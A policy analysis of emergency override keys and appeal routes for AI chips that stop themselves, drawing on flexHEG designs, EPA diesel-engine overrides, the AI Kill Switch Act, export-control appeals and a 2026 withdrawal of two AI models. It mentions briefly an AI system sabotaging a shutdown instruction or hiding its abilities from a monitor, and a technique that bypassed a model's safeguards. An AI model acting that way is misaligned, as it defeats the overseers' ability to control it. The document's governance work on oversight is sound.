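A review of a wrongful stop could take days, and a grace period could run out before the review ends. If a hospital's chips stop at night while a patient with a suspected stroke is waiting for a scan result, staff need a remedy that works in minutes. An emergency override key is a credential that restarts a stopped chip at once, for a limited time, before anyone has decided whether the stop was right. No AI chip appears to have one, and the published designs don't describe one in detail. The evidence comes from the licensing schemes in those designs, some arithmetic, and US rules that let people override locks on diesel engines and cars.

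### An override as a small licence

The simplest override for an embedded off-switch would be an ordinary licence for a small amount of work, issued in minutes. Petrie's security blocks already impose most of the limits an override needs, because each licence works only once, on the chip it was made for, and covers a fixed number of operations. To set a time limit, such as one day, the issuer would have to calculate how many operations the chip can do in that time.

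The blocks don't limit how many overrides a chip can receive in a row. The issuer could have a policy against repeats, but someone who stole the key could ignore it. A safer chip would accept two keys. The main key would sign ordinary licences. The emergency key could grant at most one day's work, and the chip would then reject it until an ordinary licence arrived. To keep a record of this through a power cut, the chip would need a few one-way fuses. A violator with 10,000 chips who stole the emergency key would gain one day's work on each, or about 3.5% of a training run of 10^25 FLOP, whereas stealing the main key would let them run the chips indefinitely.

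An override should also suspend only the check that failed. If a congested network has made the hospital's chips appear to be in an embargoed country, the override should suspend the location check and leave any compute cap in force. For the later review, it should record the time, the chips involved and the suspended check in a log that the operator can't erase.

No key can restore a chip that its own tamper response has destroyed. A key may also fail after a faulty firmware update, if the update breaks the code that checks overrides. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) left recovery from a bad update to further research.

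They also suggested a fallback that needs no key. Every flexHEG chip could return to a permanently approved version of its firmware that enforces only a basic rule, such as a maximum number of chips in a cluster. The fallback was meant to stop regulators from using compulsory updates to impose ever stricter rules, but it could also help in an emergency. If the maximum were above 64 chips, the hospital could switch to the basic rule without asking anyone. The company with 10,000 chips would have to divide them into small groups, which would make it harder to train a large model. Training methods that need little communication between groups weaken this protection.

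### Who should hold the key?

An operator that holds the key, such as a hospital, can use it even if a storm has cut every outside connection. Petrie's main design makes such a key hard to prepare, because nobody can sign an override until the chip has generated its random numbers. But Petrie also sketches a variant in which each block builds its number from a fixed ID and a counter stored in fuses. The issuer could predict these numbers, so it could reserve one for emergencies and sign the matching licence in advance. The hospital would keep this licence in a safe and could use it after a power cut, without sending any data out of the building. However, a violator would have the same kind of licence, so the override has to be small enough for the issuer to tolerate its misuse.

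If the issuer holds the key, its staff can run checks before restarting any chips, such as whether the serial numbers are on the register and whether anyone has reported the chips stolen. This requires staff on duty day and night. An outage at the issuer could also block ordinary licences and overrides together, so overrides could be unavailable in some of the cases where operators most need them. An official who wrongly refused a licence may also be reluctant to grant an override, because that would mean admitting the mistake.

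Splitting the key among several organisations avoids relying on one. Five might each hold a share, and an override would need any three of them. In a technique called threshold signing, each of the three uses its share to produce part of a signature, and the parts combine into one signature that the chip checks against a single public key. Nobody has to assemble the complete key in one place. The holders might be regulators, chip makers and medical bodies or, under a treaty, governments.

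Suppose an operator can reach each of n holders within the hour with probability a, independently of the others. The probability of reaching at least k of them is the sum, for every i from k to n, of

C(n, i) × a^i × (1 − a)^(n − i),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders from n. With five holders and a = 90%, the chance of reaching exactly three is 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1², or 7.3%. The chance of reaching exactly four is 32.8%, and of reaching all five 59.0%, so an operator could get three signatures 99.1% of the time. The same formula gives the risk of theft. The table assumes that thieves have a 1% chance of stealing each key in a given year.

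| Signatures required | Chance of reaching enough holders within the hour | Chance in a year that thieves get enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 1 in 20 |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 1 in 20 million |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 1 in 10 billion |

A single holder would be available 90% of the time and have a 1% chance of losing its key. Requiring three of five holders is better on both counts. Requiring all five protects almost perfectly against theft but would leave the hospital without help about four times in ten.

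These figures assume that problems affect each key holder independently, which is least likely to be true in the emergencies that overrides are for. If a storm damages the phone network and cuts each holder's availability to 50%, the chance of reaching three of the five also falls to 50%. The theft figures are even more sensitive to this assumption. Suppose the holders all use the same model of secure device, and each year there is a one-in-1,000 chance that thieves find a flaw in it and take all five keys. The risk of losing three keys then rises about a hundredfold, to roughly one in 1,000.

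Holders who share a government are a harder problem. If three of the five are in one country, its government can decide the outcome by ordering them to sign or to refuse. If only two are there, the government can't force an override through, but it can order both to refuse. The operator would then need signatures from all three remaining holders, and could reach all three only 73% of the time.

The number of signatures required could vary with the size of the override. Petrie and colleagues propose a quorum for changing a chip's rules so that no single party can impose excessive restrictions. A mistaken restriction is easier to tolerate if fewer signatures can lift it for a day. Two of five signatures might be enough for 64 chips, since a thief would gain very little from so few chips.

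### The emergency override on diesel engines

The closest precedent is EPA's *Emergency Vehicle Rule SCR Maintenance and Regulatory Flexibility for Nonroad Equipment* (2014), which lets manufacturers build an emergency override into diesel engines for portable generators, flood pumps and construction machines. Like truck engines, these engines can lose power because of a faulty sensor.

The agency had first proposed that operators contact the manufacturer to activate the override, which would last for 24 hours of running. Manufacturers replied that many engines had no panel for entering a code, so a technician would have to visit. They described long delays after Hurricane Sandy, when many generators needed service at once and technicians struggled to reach them. In the final rule, the EPA let manufacturers supply engines with an override that the operator can use once without asking anyone.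 It also raised the limit to 120 hours of running, or five days of continuous use.

The current text is in the eCFR, the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. It attaches several conditions:

- the override may disable emission controls only as far as the emergency requires;
- the engine must count activations in memory that survives a loss of power;
- the operator must switch the override off when the emergency ends;
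- using it again after the 120 hours requires the manufacturer's permission and a security step unique to that engine, such as a temporary code;
- within 60 days, the operator must report what happened and name an official who can confirm the emergency.

An emergency exists when the condition of the emission controls poses a significant risk to human life, directly or indirectly. The eCFR gives the example of an engine that powers a data centre routing 911 calls. Some commenters wanted the definition to include risks to property and public welfare. The EPA refused because people generally run engines for a beneficial purpose, so a broader exception could have covered most ordinary use.

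The EPA can decide afterwards whether it was reasonable to think that lives were at risk. It can penalise an operator who had no good reason, and reduce the penalty for one who acted in good faith. Reasonable belief seems the right test for a chip override too, because a hospital shouldn't have to prove that a patient would have died.

It is unclear how often operators use the engine override. In its forecasts, the EPA assumed about 100 uses a year across a dozen manufacturers to estimate the paperwork, but also thought operators might never use it. EPA's *Standards of Performance for Stationary Compression Ignition Internal Combustion Engines* (2016) extended the override to stationary engines, which the earlier rule had left out.

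A chip regulator could copy most of these terms for the hospital. In 120 hours, the hospital's 64 chips would do about 0.1% of a 10^25 FLOP training run, whereas a developer with 100,000 chips could finish the whole run. One free activation per engine makes sense because each engine adds only a little pollution. For chips, the regulator should instead limit the total work each operator can do under an override, as with a grace period.

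### Restarting a disabled car

California has a similar rule for car dealers who finance the cars they sell and fit a device that can stop a car from starting if the buyer misses a payment. Under the law, as FindLaw reproduces it, the dealer must promise to warn the buyer five days before disabling the car on contracts with weekly payments, and ten days before on others. A final warning must follow at least 48 hours before the car is disabled. The dealer must also tell the buyer that, in an emergency, the buyer will be able to start the car for at least 24 hours after it is first disabled. Each violation carries a fine of up to $2,000. The five-day and ten-day warnings are newer than the other protections. The digest of the California Legislature's *AB 265* (2015) describes the law at that time as requiring only the 48-hour warning and the emergency start.

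The law doesn't require the buyer to prove the emergency or get anyone's approval, which suits someone who has to drive to a hospital at night. But the 24 hours begin when the dealer disables the car, so a buyer whose emergency comes on the third day has no guaranteed restart. The 120 hours on a diesel engine begin only when the operator activates the override. Chips should follow the engine rule, because a chip might stop on a Saturday and not be needed for an urgent scan until Monday.

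Car locks have false triggers too. According to insideARM's *CFPB Focuses on Junk Fees, Credit Reporting, and COVID-19 Relief Funds*, examiners from the US consumer finance regulator found that loan companies had sometimes activated them against buyers who were not behind on their payments. An emergency restart lets such a buyer drive immediately, without first settling the dispute over payments.

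### How an override could go wrong

Some designers of hardware limits would object to any override that an operator can use alone. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo on the same technology, calls it essential that nobody can bypass a chip's check without permanently disabling the chip. It also doubts that later penalties are enough, since an AI catastrophe could make them pointless. The engine rule relies on such penalties to deter misuse, so this is a good reason not to apply it to a cluster of 100,000 chips. The objection is much weaker for 64 chips, unless the aim is to stop people from running a dangerous model that already exists. In that case, even the hospital should need outside approval.

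Operators might also start to use the override routinely. In the earlier example of 1,000 monitored clusters, a test flagged about ten innocent operators and two violators. All of them would have a reason to use an override, and if using it had no consequences, the innocent ones would have little reason to repair a faulty sensor or connection. The engine rule discourages routine use by requiring a report before a reset, unless the manufacturer has evidence that the emergency is continuing. The EPA also recommends an alarm that stays on until the reset.

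US health-privacy rules require hospitals to have a procedure for reaching electronic patient records in an emergency. Many record systems let a doctor open a restricted file after giving a reason, subject to a later audit. The audit is useful only if overrides are rare enough for someone to read the reasons. A chip regulator should therefore treat frequent overrides as a sign that the limit is faulty, and fix the limit.

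A key holder who gets a call at three in the morning and hears that patients may die will probably sign without checking much. More training might help a little, but it would be better to limit the harm from a wrong approval by keeping each override small. A government might also order a holder to approve a favoured company or refuse a foreign hospital. Choosing holders in different countries makes such interference harder, and a public record of approvals and refusals would make it easier to notice.

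An override adds another system that can fail, but it doesn't create the danger that Nvidia sees in kill switches, because a hacker with the emergency key could start chips but not stop them. If every holder lost its share of the key, the chips would still run on ordinary licences. The greater risk is that an issuer shortens its grace periods because an override exists, and then one outage blocks both licences and overrides. The emergency service should therefore have its own network connections and signing machines, and preferably its own staff.

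### Which work should qualify in advance?

In an emergency, there may be no time to decide who deserves an override, so some operators should qualify beforehand. The EPA does this for ambulances and fire trucks, whose manufacturers can get approval for design changes that prevent the emission controls from cutting engine power. Ordinary machines have only the temporary override. Commenters asked the agency to add search-and-rescue trucks and police vehicles but gave no specific evidence that these had the same problems. The agency chose to decide such cases one by one. A manufacturer must show that the vehicle will regularly serve in emergencies and that its emission controls may prevent it from doing its job.

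A regulation that CustomsMobile reproduces sets a similar test for off-road equipment. The agency may consider how often the equipment will be used in emergencies, how likely the emission controls are to endanger someone, and whether the temporary override already addresses the risk. The mere possibility that someone will later fit firefighting equipment to a machine doesn't count.

By these standards, the hospital's diagnostic service should qualify if it regularly reads urgent scans and staff have no quick substitute. A hospital that used its chips only for research would not. The university's month-long climate simulation wouldn't qualify either, but storm forecasts run on the same chips for the emergency services might.

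A certificate should cover a particular service and a fixed number of chips. This is especially important for hospitals that rent computing from a large company. Without these limits, a company with 10,000 chips could claim an override for all of them because 64 serve a hospital.

No single body is well placed to issue these certificates, because a health regulator probably can't tell how many chips are in a data centre and the chip issuer knows little about medicine. It would make sense for the regulator to certify that a delay would endanger patients and for the issuer to register the chips. Someone outside the hospital should also confirm each emergency afterwards. The eCFR lists a hospital administrator among the officials who can confirm an emergency for an engine, but an administrator isn't a reliable witness if the hospital itself is under suspicion.

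Certified operators should have to test their override regularly, since staff might otherwise discover during an emergency that the licence in the safe doesn't work. IBM, for example, sells mainframes with dormant spare processors that customers can switch on after a disaster, and lets them rehearse the activation beforehand.

Some emergencies will affect operators that nobody thought to certify. The EPA avoided defining an emergency more precisely because it could not foresee every case. An uncertified operator could apply to the holders of a split key and explain the risk to life, which might take an hour rather than a minute. A company whose commercial training run has stopped could rarely show such a risk. It may be losing $660,000 a day, but if it has a recent checkpoint, the loss is mostly money, and it would have to appeal to get its chips running again.

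## What appeal would a wrongly stopped operator have under national law?

No country is known to have an appeal procedure for AI chips that stop themselves. The closest guides, mostly American, are a bill about shutting down large AI systems, the existing rules for export-control appeals, court decisions about those rules, and a June 2026 case in which the government forced a company to withdraw two AI models. Based on these sources, a wrongly stopped operator could usually complain to the agency responsible, but its chips would probably stay off while it waited, and a court might refuse to look at the facts.

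### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, and it has not become law. It would cover large developers' AI systems rather than chips, but it describes an appeal in more detail than any chip proposal does. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to suspend or shut down a system after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These include a system sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its abilities from a monitor, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

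The developer would have 48 hours from the order to petition the Secretary for reconsideration. The petition would not suspend the order. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The developer would also have 60 days from the order to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review it, and waiting for the Secretary's decision would not extend that deadline.

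A developer that petitioned at the deadline could therefore wait seven days for a first answer. If the same procedure applied to the company with 10,000 chips, the wait would cost about $4.6 million in idle chips. Petitioning immediately would cut the cost to $3.3 million, but the company might need most of the 48 hours to find out why its chips had stopped. A fairer deadline for chips would start when the operator received the fault log.

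Under the bill, the Secretary must consult two other senior officials and make a determination before anything stops. An automatic hardware limit would act before any official reviewed the case. A petition for "reconsideration" could therefore be the first time anyone considered the facts, and five days is a long time to wait for a first review.

If silence counts as refusal, the operator at least knows when the agency's review is over. But if a faulty update stopped thousands of clusters, the agency could fall so far behind that every petition would fail on the fifth day without anyone reading it. A chip regulator could reverse the default for clusters as small as the hospital's and let the chips restart if no answer came, because such clusters could do very little of a large training run in a week.

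The company couldn't realistically defy the order while appealing, since the fine could reach $20 million a day, about 30 times what it loses from idle chips. The D.C. Circuit could probably suspend the order during its review, as federal appeals courts normally can, but it would want evidence of irreparable harm, and judges often don't count lost money as irreparable. A danger to patients would be a stronger argument, but the hospital might not be allowed to make it.

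Only the company that received the order could petition. If the Secretary shut down a developer's model that the hospital used, the hospital would have to persuade the developer to appeal, and the developer might prefer to settle quickly on other terms. The developer would have to tell operators and users about the order and how it might affect them, but only "to the extent practicable" and only after the order had been made. The hospital would learn why its service had failed but would have no chance to object.

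The bill offers users some indirect protection. When writing the general rule on what shutdown abilities developers must maintain, the Secretary must consider graduated measures, such as throttling a system, disabling one of its capabilities or moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. A particular order, however, need only be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The hospital would be better protected if the Secretary had to check who depended on a system before each order, at least when there was time.

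The bill exempts organisations that run or provide an AI system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A university running its own model would be exempt, but one that relied on a commercial model could still lose access, because the exemption depends on the provider's business. The bill applies only to developers that earned at least $500 million from AI in the previous year, and to systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing. At $2.74 an hour each, 10,000 chips would take about five months to reach that amount. Chip limits could affect far smaller operators, many of which have no lawyers who could prepare a petition in 48 hours.

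### If a chip licence were an export authorisation

A chip-licensing scheme in the United States might well come under export-control law, which already governs sales of AI chips abroad. Appeals would then follow the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* (15 CFR part 756). Nearly all of its terms differ from the bill's.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Export-control appeals |
|---|---|---|
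| Who may appeal | The company that received the order | Any person "directly and adversely affected" |
| Time to file | 48 hours | 45 days |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The Under Secretary who heads the bureau, or a delegate |
| Time to decide | Five days | "A reasonable time" |
| Hearing | None mentioned | Informal, if the Under Secretary agrees |
| Effect on the stop | None | None, unless the Under Secretary grants a stay |
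| Review in court | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days | Very limited |

The export rules are better for an operator in some ways, because they allow a stay (a suspension of the restriction during the appeal) and require written reasons. A hospital that relied on someone else's chips might also be able to appeal, although the bureau could argue that a customer is only indirectly affected. The main weakness is that the bureau has no deadline for deciding. Each month of waiting would cost the company about $20 million, and the bureau's silence would not count as a refusal.

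An operator might also have no official action to appeal. The rules cover "an administrative action taken by BIS", and the 45 days to appeal run from the date on a written notice. If a tamper sensor misfires or a manufacturer's server rejects a valid request, BIS has arguably taken no action and sent no notice. The operator might have to apply for a new licence and be refused before it could appeal. A chip regulation could solve this by treating every stop as an official action and requiring an automatic notice that gives the cause.

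Nobody can use part 756 to challenge a regulation, though anyone may ask the bureau to change one. If a regulation defined AI training so broadly that it included climate simulations, the university couldn't appeal against the definition. A company also can't use part 756 to challenge a decision to keep it on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that generally may not receive US exports.

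Courts offer little help because the U.S. Code section *Administrative procedure* exempts most export-control functions from the law under which people normally sue federal agencies. An operator could still claim that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers, but this claim is narrow and hard to win, as *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows. In 2020, the Commerce Department put Changji, which runs a spinning mill in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, on the Entity List for using forced labour. Changji disputed the finding and asked the department to remove it. Two years later it was still on the list, and the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing while the lawsuit continued.

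The court compared such claims to "a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. To win, a claimant must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a clear and mandatory prohibition. Routine mistakes about the law or the facts are not enough, and judges defer further to the government on national security. This is a poor standard for false triggers because most are mistakes of fact, so an operator could lose even after proving that its chips never left the building.

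The D.C. Circuit also doubted that this kind of claim covers an agency's failure to follow its own regulations, so an operator might have no remedy if the bureau took an unreasonable time to decide. *Contrary to National Security*, an article in the Columbia Journal of Transnational Law, describes a similar result for the delivery company FedEx, which objected that the bureau could penalise it for unknowingly carrying restricted items. The court dismissed FedEx's claim, though the article says it might have done better under the ordinary standard.

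An operator that got into court might not see the evidence against it, because the export rules let the government show classified material to the judge in private. Congress could considerably improve an operator's chances by including ordinary judicial review in any law that created chip licences. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably give developers this kind of review, because it names a court and does not limit the grounds for review.

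### How two withdrawn AI models came back

The government has already used export controls to stop people from using AI models. On 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models it had released three days earlier. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

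Whether this was a false trigger depends on disputed facts. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, took the opposing view and described the technique as making a cyber weapon usable. The case of American users is clearer, since the restriction did not apply to them and they lost access only because nobody could complete the nationality check. A fail-closed chip would likewise stop an innocent operator if a required check could not be completed.

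On 26 June, the department exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the letter. A stop of that length would cost the company with 10,000 chips about $12.5 million. Under the timetable in the AI Kill Switch Act, Anthropic would have had to petition by the afternoon of Sunday 14 June, and the lack of an answer by Friday 19 June would have counted as a refusal.

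None of the public accounts mentions a formal appeal. Anthropic describes working with officials to review the evidence and training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the department withdrew the controls after the bureau evaluated the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that Lutnick's letter also cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively. Maldonado calls the outcome "a negotiated settlement conducted through private letters" in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*. Anthropic might have filed an appeal without announcing it, but negotiation seems to have brought the models back.

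Anthropic might have preferred to negotiate because an appeal under part 756 would have gone to Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, whose superior, Lutnick, had signed the letter. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. An official would rarely find it easy to overrule a superior, so appeals against a chip issuer should go to someone outside the issuer's chain of command.

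One customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the case after the controls ended, so no court decided whether the order was lawful. Its lawyer said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process," according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

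The order's legal basis remains uncertain. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a user's prompt doesn't release the model's underlying technology, so it may not be an export. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions in which the bureau treated remote access to cloud software as outside its controls. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face but calls the letter "standardless".

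The department would have a stronger legal position with chips, because they are physical goods that it already controls. Renewing permission to use a chip already abroad is less obviously an export, so the government would probably have to make renewal a condition of the original sale. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has fairly often sent similar private letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Such letters go to the exporter, so an operator abroad might learn of a decision only when its chips stopped.

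Negotiation worked for Anthropic partly because it promised the government early access to new models, staff to help with testing and a large amount of computing power. A wrongly stopped university would have much less to bargain with. An innocent operator might also accept new restrictions just to get its chips running again. Anthropic maintained that the bypass exposed no special danger, yet it accepted a classifier that blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

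### A hearing before or after the stop

The American constitutional test for when someone is entitled to a hearing comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 U.S. Supreme Court case. Eldridge began receiving disability benefits in 1968. In 1972, a state agency sent him a questionnaire about his condition, and the government later stopped the payments. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the Court had to decide whether he should have had a chance to present evidence at a hearing before the payments stopped.

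In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure together with the likely value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of providing those safeguards. It decided that a hearing after the payments stopped was enough. Under the system in that case, someone who won the later hearing received all the missed payments. An operator can't get its lost computing time back in the same way, even if someone eventually pays for it, and a patient may not be able to wait.

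The arithmetic for grace periods gives a rough version of this test, because a day of hearing before the stop is like an extra day of grace. Let p again be the probability of a violation, c the daily cost of stopping an innocent operator, and h the daily harm from a violator. If the hearing takes equally long before or after the stop, it should come first when

(1 − p)c > ph.

The next table assumes that the alarm is right 15% of the time and that a violator does $1,000 of harm per chip per day, which matches the earlier assumption of $10 million a day for 10,000 chips. The hospital's costs count only its rent and the extra staff time, not harm to patients.

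| Operator | Saved per day by hearing the case first | Expected harm per day | Better time for the hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | $25,000 | $9,600 | Before the stop |
| University | $56,000 | $150,000 | After the stop |
| Company | $560,000 | $1.5 million | After the stop |

The hospital gets a hearing before its chips are stopped because they do more valuable work in a day than the other operators' chips and pose no more risk. The other two results depend heavily on what share of alarms involve a violator. If only 1% did, as might be true of missed licence renewals, all three operators should get a hearing first. For the company, stopping the chips first becomes the better choice at about 6%. As with grace periods, a nearly complete training run is an exception, because even a fairly weak alarm could justify stopping it before the hearing.

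A hearing after the stop is acceptable only if it comes quickly. Most disputes about false triggers would depend on fault logs, serial numbers and repair records, so a technically trained reviewer could often reach a first decision within hours, without live witnesses. The restriction should also let the operator run diagnostics. The June order initially barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models, and Rozenshtein pointed out that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

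Many operators could not use the *Mathews* test in court. Foreign organisations with no property or presence in the United States generally can't claim US constitutional protections, and Huizenga's version of the Chip Security Act excludes chips inside the country. If chip licences followed the same pattern, the operators at risk of a wrongful stop would mostly be foreign. A US hospital would have a stronger constitutional claim but might never be subject to the limit. Congress could give foreign operators the same hearing by statute. American chip companies might welcome this, since buyers will be wary of chips that a government can stop without explanation.

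### Someone outside the agency

Both American procedures begin by asking the responsible department to reconsider its decision. Several critics of the June order want more independence or clearer rules. War on the Rocks recommends that Congress create a body to evaluate AI models and, separately, a narrow emergency power with written determinations, strict time limits and judicial review. The government would bear the burden of proof. Maldonado asks for written notice, a chance to fix the problem, fixed deadlines and an appeal, so that the government can't switch companies off based on verbal claims.

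The burden of proof matters a great deal in chip cases because an operator can show an inspector where its chips are now, but can't easily prove that none of them was ever in a forbidden country. It would be fairer to make the issuer produce the measurement or record that caused the stop, and let the operator challenge it. Evidence that would reveal how to defeat a sensor could go to a technical reviewer with a security clearance.

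The European Union's Digital Services Act offers a working example of outside review, although it concerns social media. Under Article 21, a user whose post or account a platform has removed can take the dispute to an out-of-court body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. People who reported a post and disagree with the platform's response can do the same. The user chooses the body and pays little or nothing, and a platform that loses pays the body's fees. Either side can still go to court.

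Certified bodies could suit chip disputes because their staff could learn to read fault logs, and several bodies could share the work if a faulty update stopped thousands of operators at once. Letting complainants choose the body creates a risk, because a body that earns a fee for each case has some reason to be lenient. A chip regulator could assign cases at random instead.

But the European timetable is much too slow for chips. A body has up to 90 days to decide, or 180 in very complex disputes. Ninety days of idle chips would cost the company about $59 million, and the university's month-long simulation should have finished long before then. The decisions are also not binding. A platform may choose to restore a post to avoid bad publicity, but an issuer that believes a cluster is dangerous would probably ignore advice to restart it. Chip reviewers would need to decide within days and have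 the power to order at least a temporary restart.

The European bodies must also report each year how many disputes they receive, how these end and how long they take. Similar reports would be valuable for chips, but a regulator would have to be careful when interpreting the share of appealed stops that reviewers overturned. Operators will mostly appeal when they expect to win, which pushes the share up, but the reports would miss the many brief false triggers that end before anyone files an appeal.

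Even a fast and binding European procedure might not help a European hospital if an American issuer had stopped its chips. A reviewer in Europe could rule that the stop was wrong, but only someone with the signing key could issue a new licence. Unless the two governments had agreed to follow each other's rulings, the hospital would still depend on the export-control appeal in Washington.

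## Who would judge a false trigger under an international agreement?

No treaty limits AI chips today, so nobody has had to judge a false trigger under one. This section draws on a draft agreement, design papers, arithmetic, and two international bodies that review accusations in other fields.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for runs above 10^22. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that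 is open to monitoring. This would include the hospital with 64 chips, the university with 1,000 and the company with 10,000.

### How a trigger becomes an accusation

Under national law, a wrongly stopped operator has a dispute with its regulator. A stopped chip would also raise doubts about the government's compliance with the draft treaty, because each government promises not to permit any organisation in its jurisdiction to exceed the limits. For example, the 1,000 chips running the university's month-long climate simulation at 40% of their rated speed would pass 10^24 FLOP on the 29th day. If the monitoring system misclassified the simulation as AI training, the chips would stop, and it would look to other countries as if the university's government had failed to prevent an illegal run.

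Even a correct trigger may be weak evidence that a government broke the agreement. A private laboratory might train a forbidden model in secret, and its government might halt and report the run as soon as it found out, as the draft requires.

Two provisions make a mistake more serious. If AI development breaks the limits without authorisation, the coalition must assume it is aimed at superintelligence. A country with "credible evidence" of such work may also take "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues intend these as a last resort, normally after sanctions. The coalition's council would review each action, but a review couldn't undo a strike on a data centre that was doing legitimate work, such as climate forecasting.

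The operator's interests may also differ from its government's. A government might decline to defend a university because it wants something else from the accusing country, or it might blame a company to clear itself. If the chips belong to a foreign firm, the host country may see little reason to spend diplomatic effort on them.

### Should the chip's signal settle the matter?

Supporters of automatic consequences can argue that if the chips kept running until a government explained itself, a large cluster might finish training a forbidden model first. Under the draft, a government has 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to explain. At 40% of rated speed, 100,000 H100s would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, and the company's 10,000 would take less than three days.

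Automatic limits also avoid a political veto. The draft's Executive Council, which would decide whether a country had broken the treaty, initially consists of the United States and China. It acts only by consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself or an ally. A compute cap built into the chips would stop American and Chinese clusters at the same limit. The scheme from Al Ramiah and colleagues uses such caps to halt a run that is about to exceed its authorised compute. In some versions, the chip also disables itself if it detects possible tampering.

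These are good reasons to stop the chips quickly, but they don't show that a stop proves a breach. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. That figure applies to cooperative cloud providers, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who disguise their work. No published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use. Because innocent operators far outnumber violators, even a fairly accurate detector could produce mostly false alarms.

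Automatic penalties would also give hostile governments a reason to cause false triggers. If a failed location check led to sanctions, a rival could try to cause a failure by disrupting the network around a data centre.

It therefore makes sense to let the chip stop itself for a short time and have people decide what the stop means. An inquiry could begin within the hour, with sanctions imposed only after a finding. Supporters of automatic rules could object that governments would stall the inquiry. That is a serious problem, so what happens to the chips during a deadlock is one of the most important choices in the treaty.

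### What the proposals provide, and where they are silent

Under the draft, any member country may raise a concern about another. If the other country's explanation doesn't resolve it, the country that raised the concern can ask the Executive Council for help. The council can tell the coalition's technical body to gather documents and hold closed sessions with experts. It can also approve a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host must give access within 24 hours, and both governments must approve the inspectors. If the council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring or the surrender of chips, and can call for sanctions.

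This could work reasonably well between two governments, but the university can't start the procedure itself. A private operator can't appeal under the articles on chip monitoring, inspections and disputes. Elsewhere, the draft lets researchers and organisations ask the technical body to clarify or change the boundaries of restricted research. Extending that right to operators whose chips have stopped would be a modest change.

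The draft also does not specify who would restart a chip. It allows for remote controls that would let the council disable chips "if compliance cannot be verified", a fail-closed rule. If a restart counted as a council decision, it would need consensus, and either member could keep a foreign hospital's chips off indefinitely. There might also be too few inspections, because the draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections per country per year. If a faulty firmware update stopped 50 clusters in one country, checking them would take more than 20 inspections, and raising the limit also requires consensus.

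The draft would help an innocent operator a great deal by putting inspectors on site, where they could check a suspicious reading within hours. Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors because they think owners could bypass remote monitoring on current chips. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training run above 10^22 FLOP in person. At sensitive facilities, such as military data centres, the draft gives foreign inspectors less access and relies more on automated checks. Alarms there would therefore depend most heavily on sensors, and fewer outsiders could confirm that a sensor was wrong.

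Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an international body define the compute caps, certify chip designs and oversee firmware updates. Their framework covers governance (setting rules), enforcement (securing compliance) and verification (checking compliance). They describe automatic halts and refused renewals in their accounts of caps and offline licensing, but no procedure for contesting either. They do propose that an expert panel meet regularly, but its job would be to revise the thresholds.

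In the flexHEG papers by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, a quorum of governments could control changes to the rules inside the chips. This protects operators against a bad rule, but the university's problem is that a good rule was applied to the wrong facts. The quorum could perhaps also order a restart, though assembling several governments to correct one classifier's mistake would be slow.

### What the chips' records can prove

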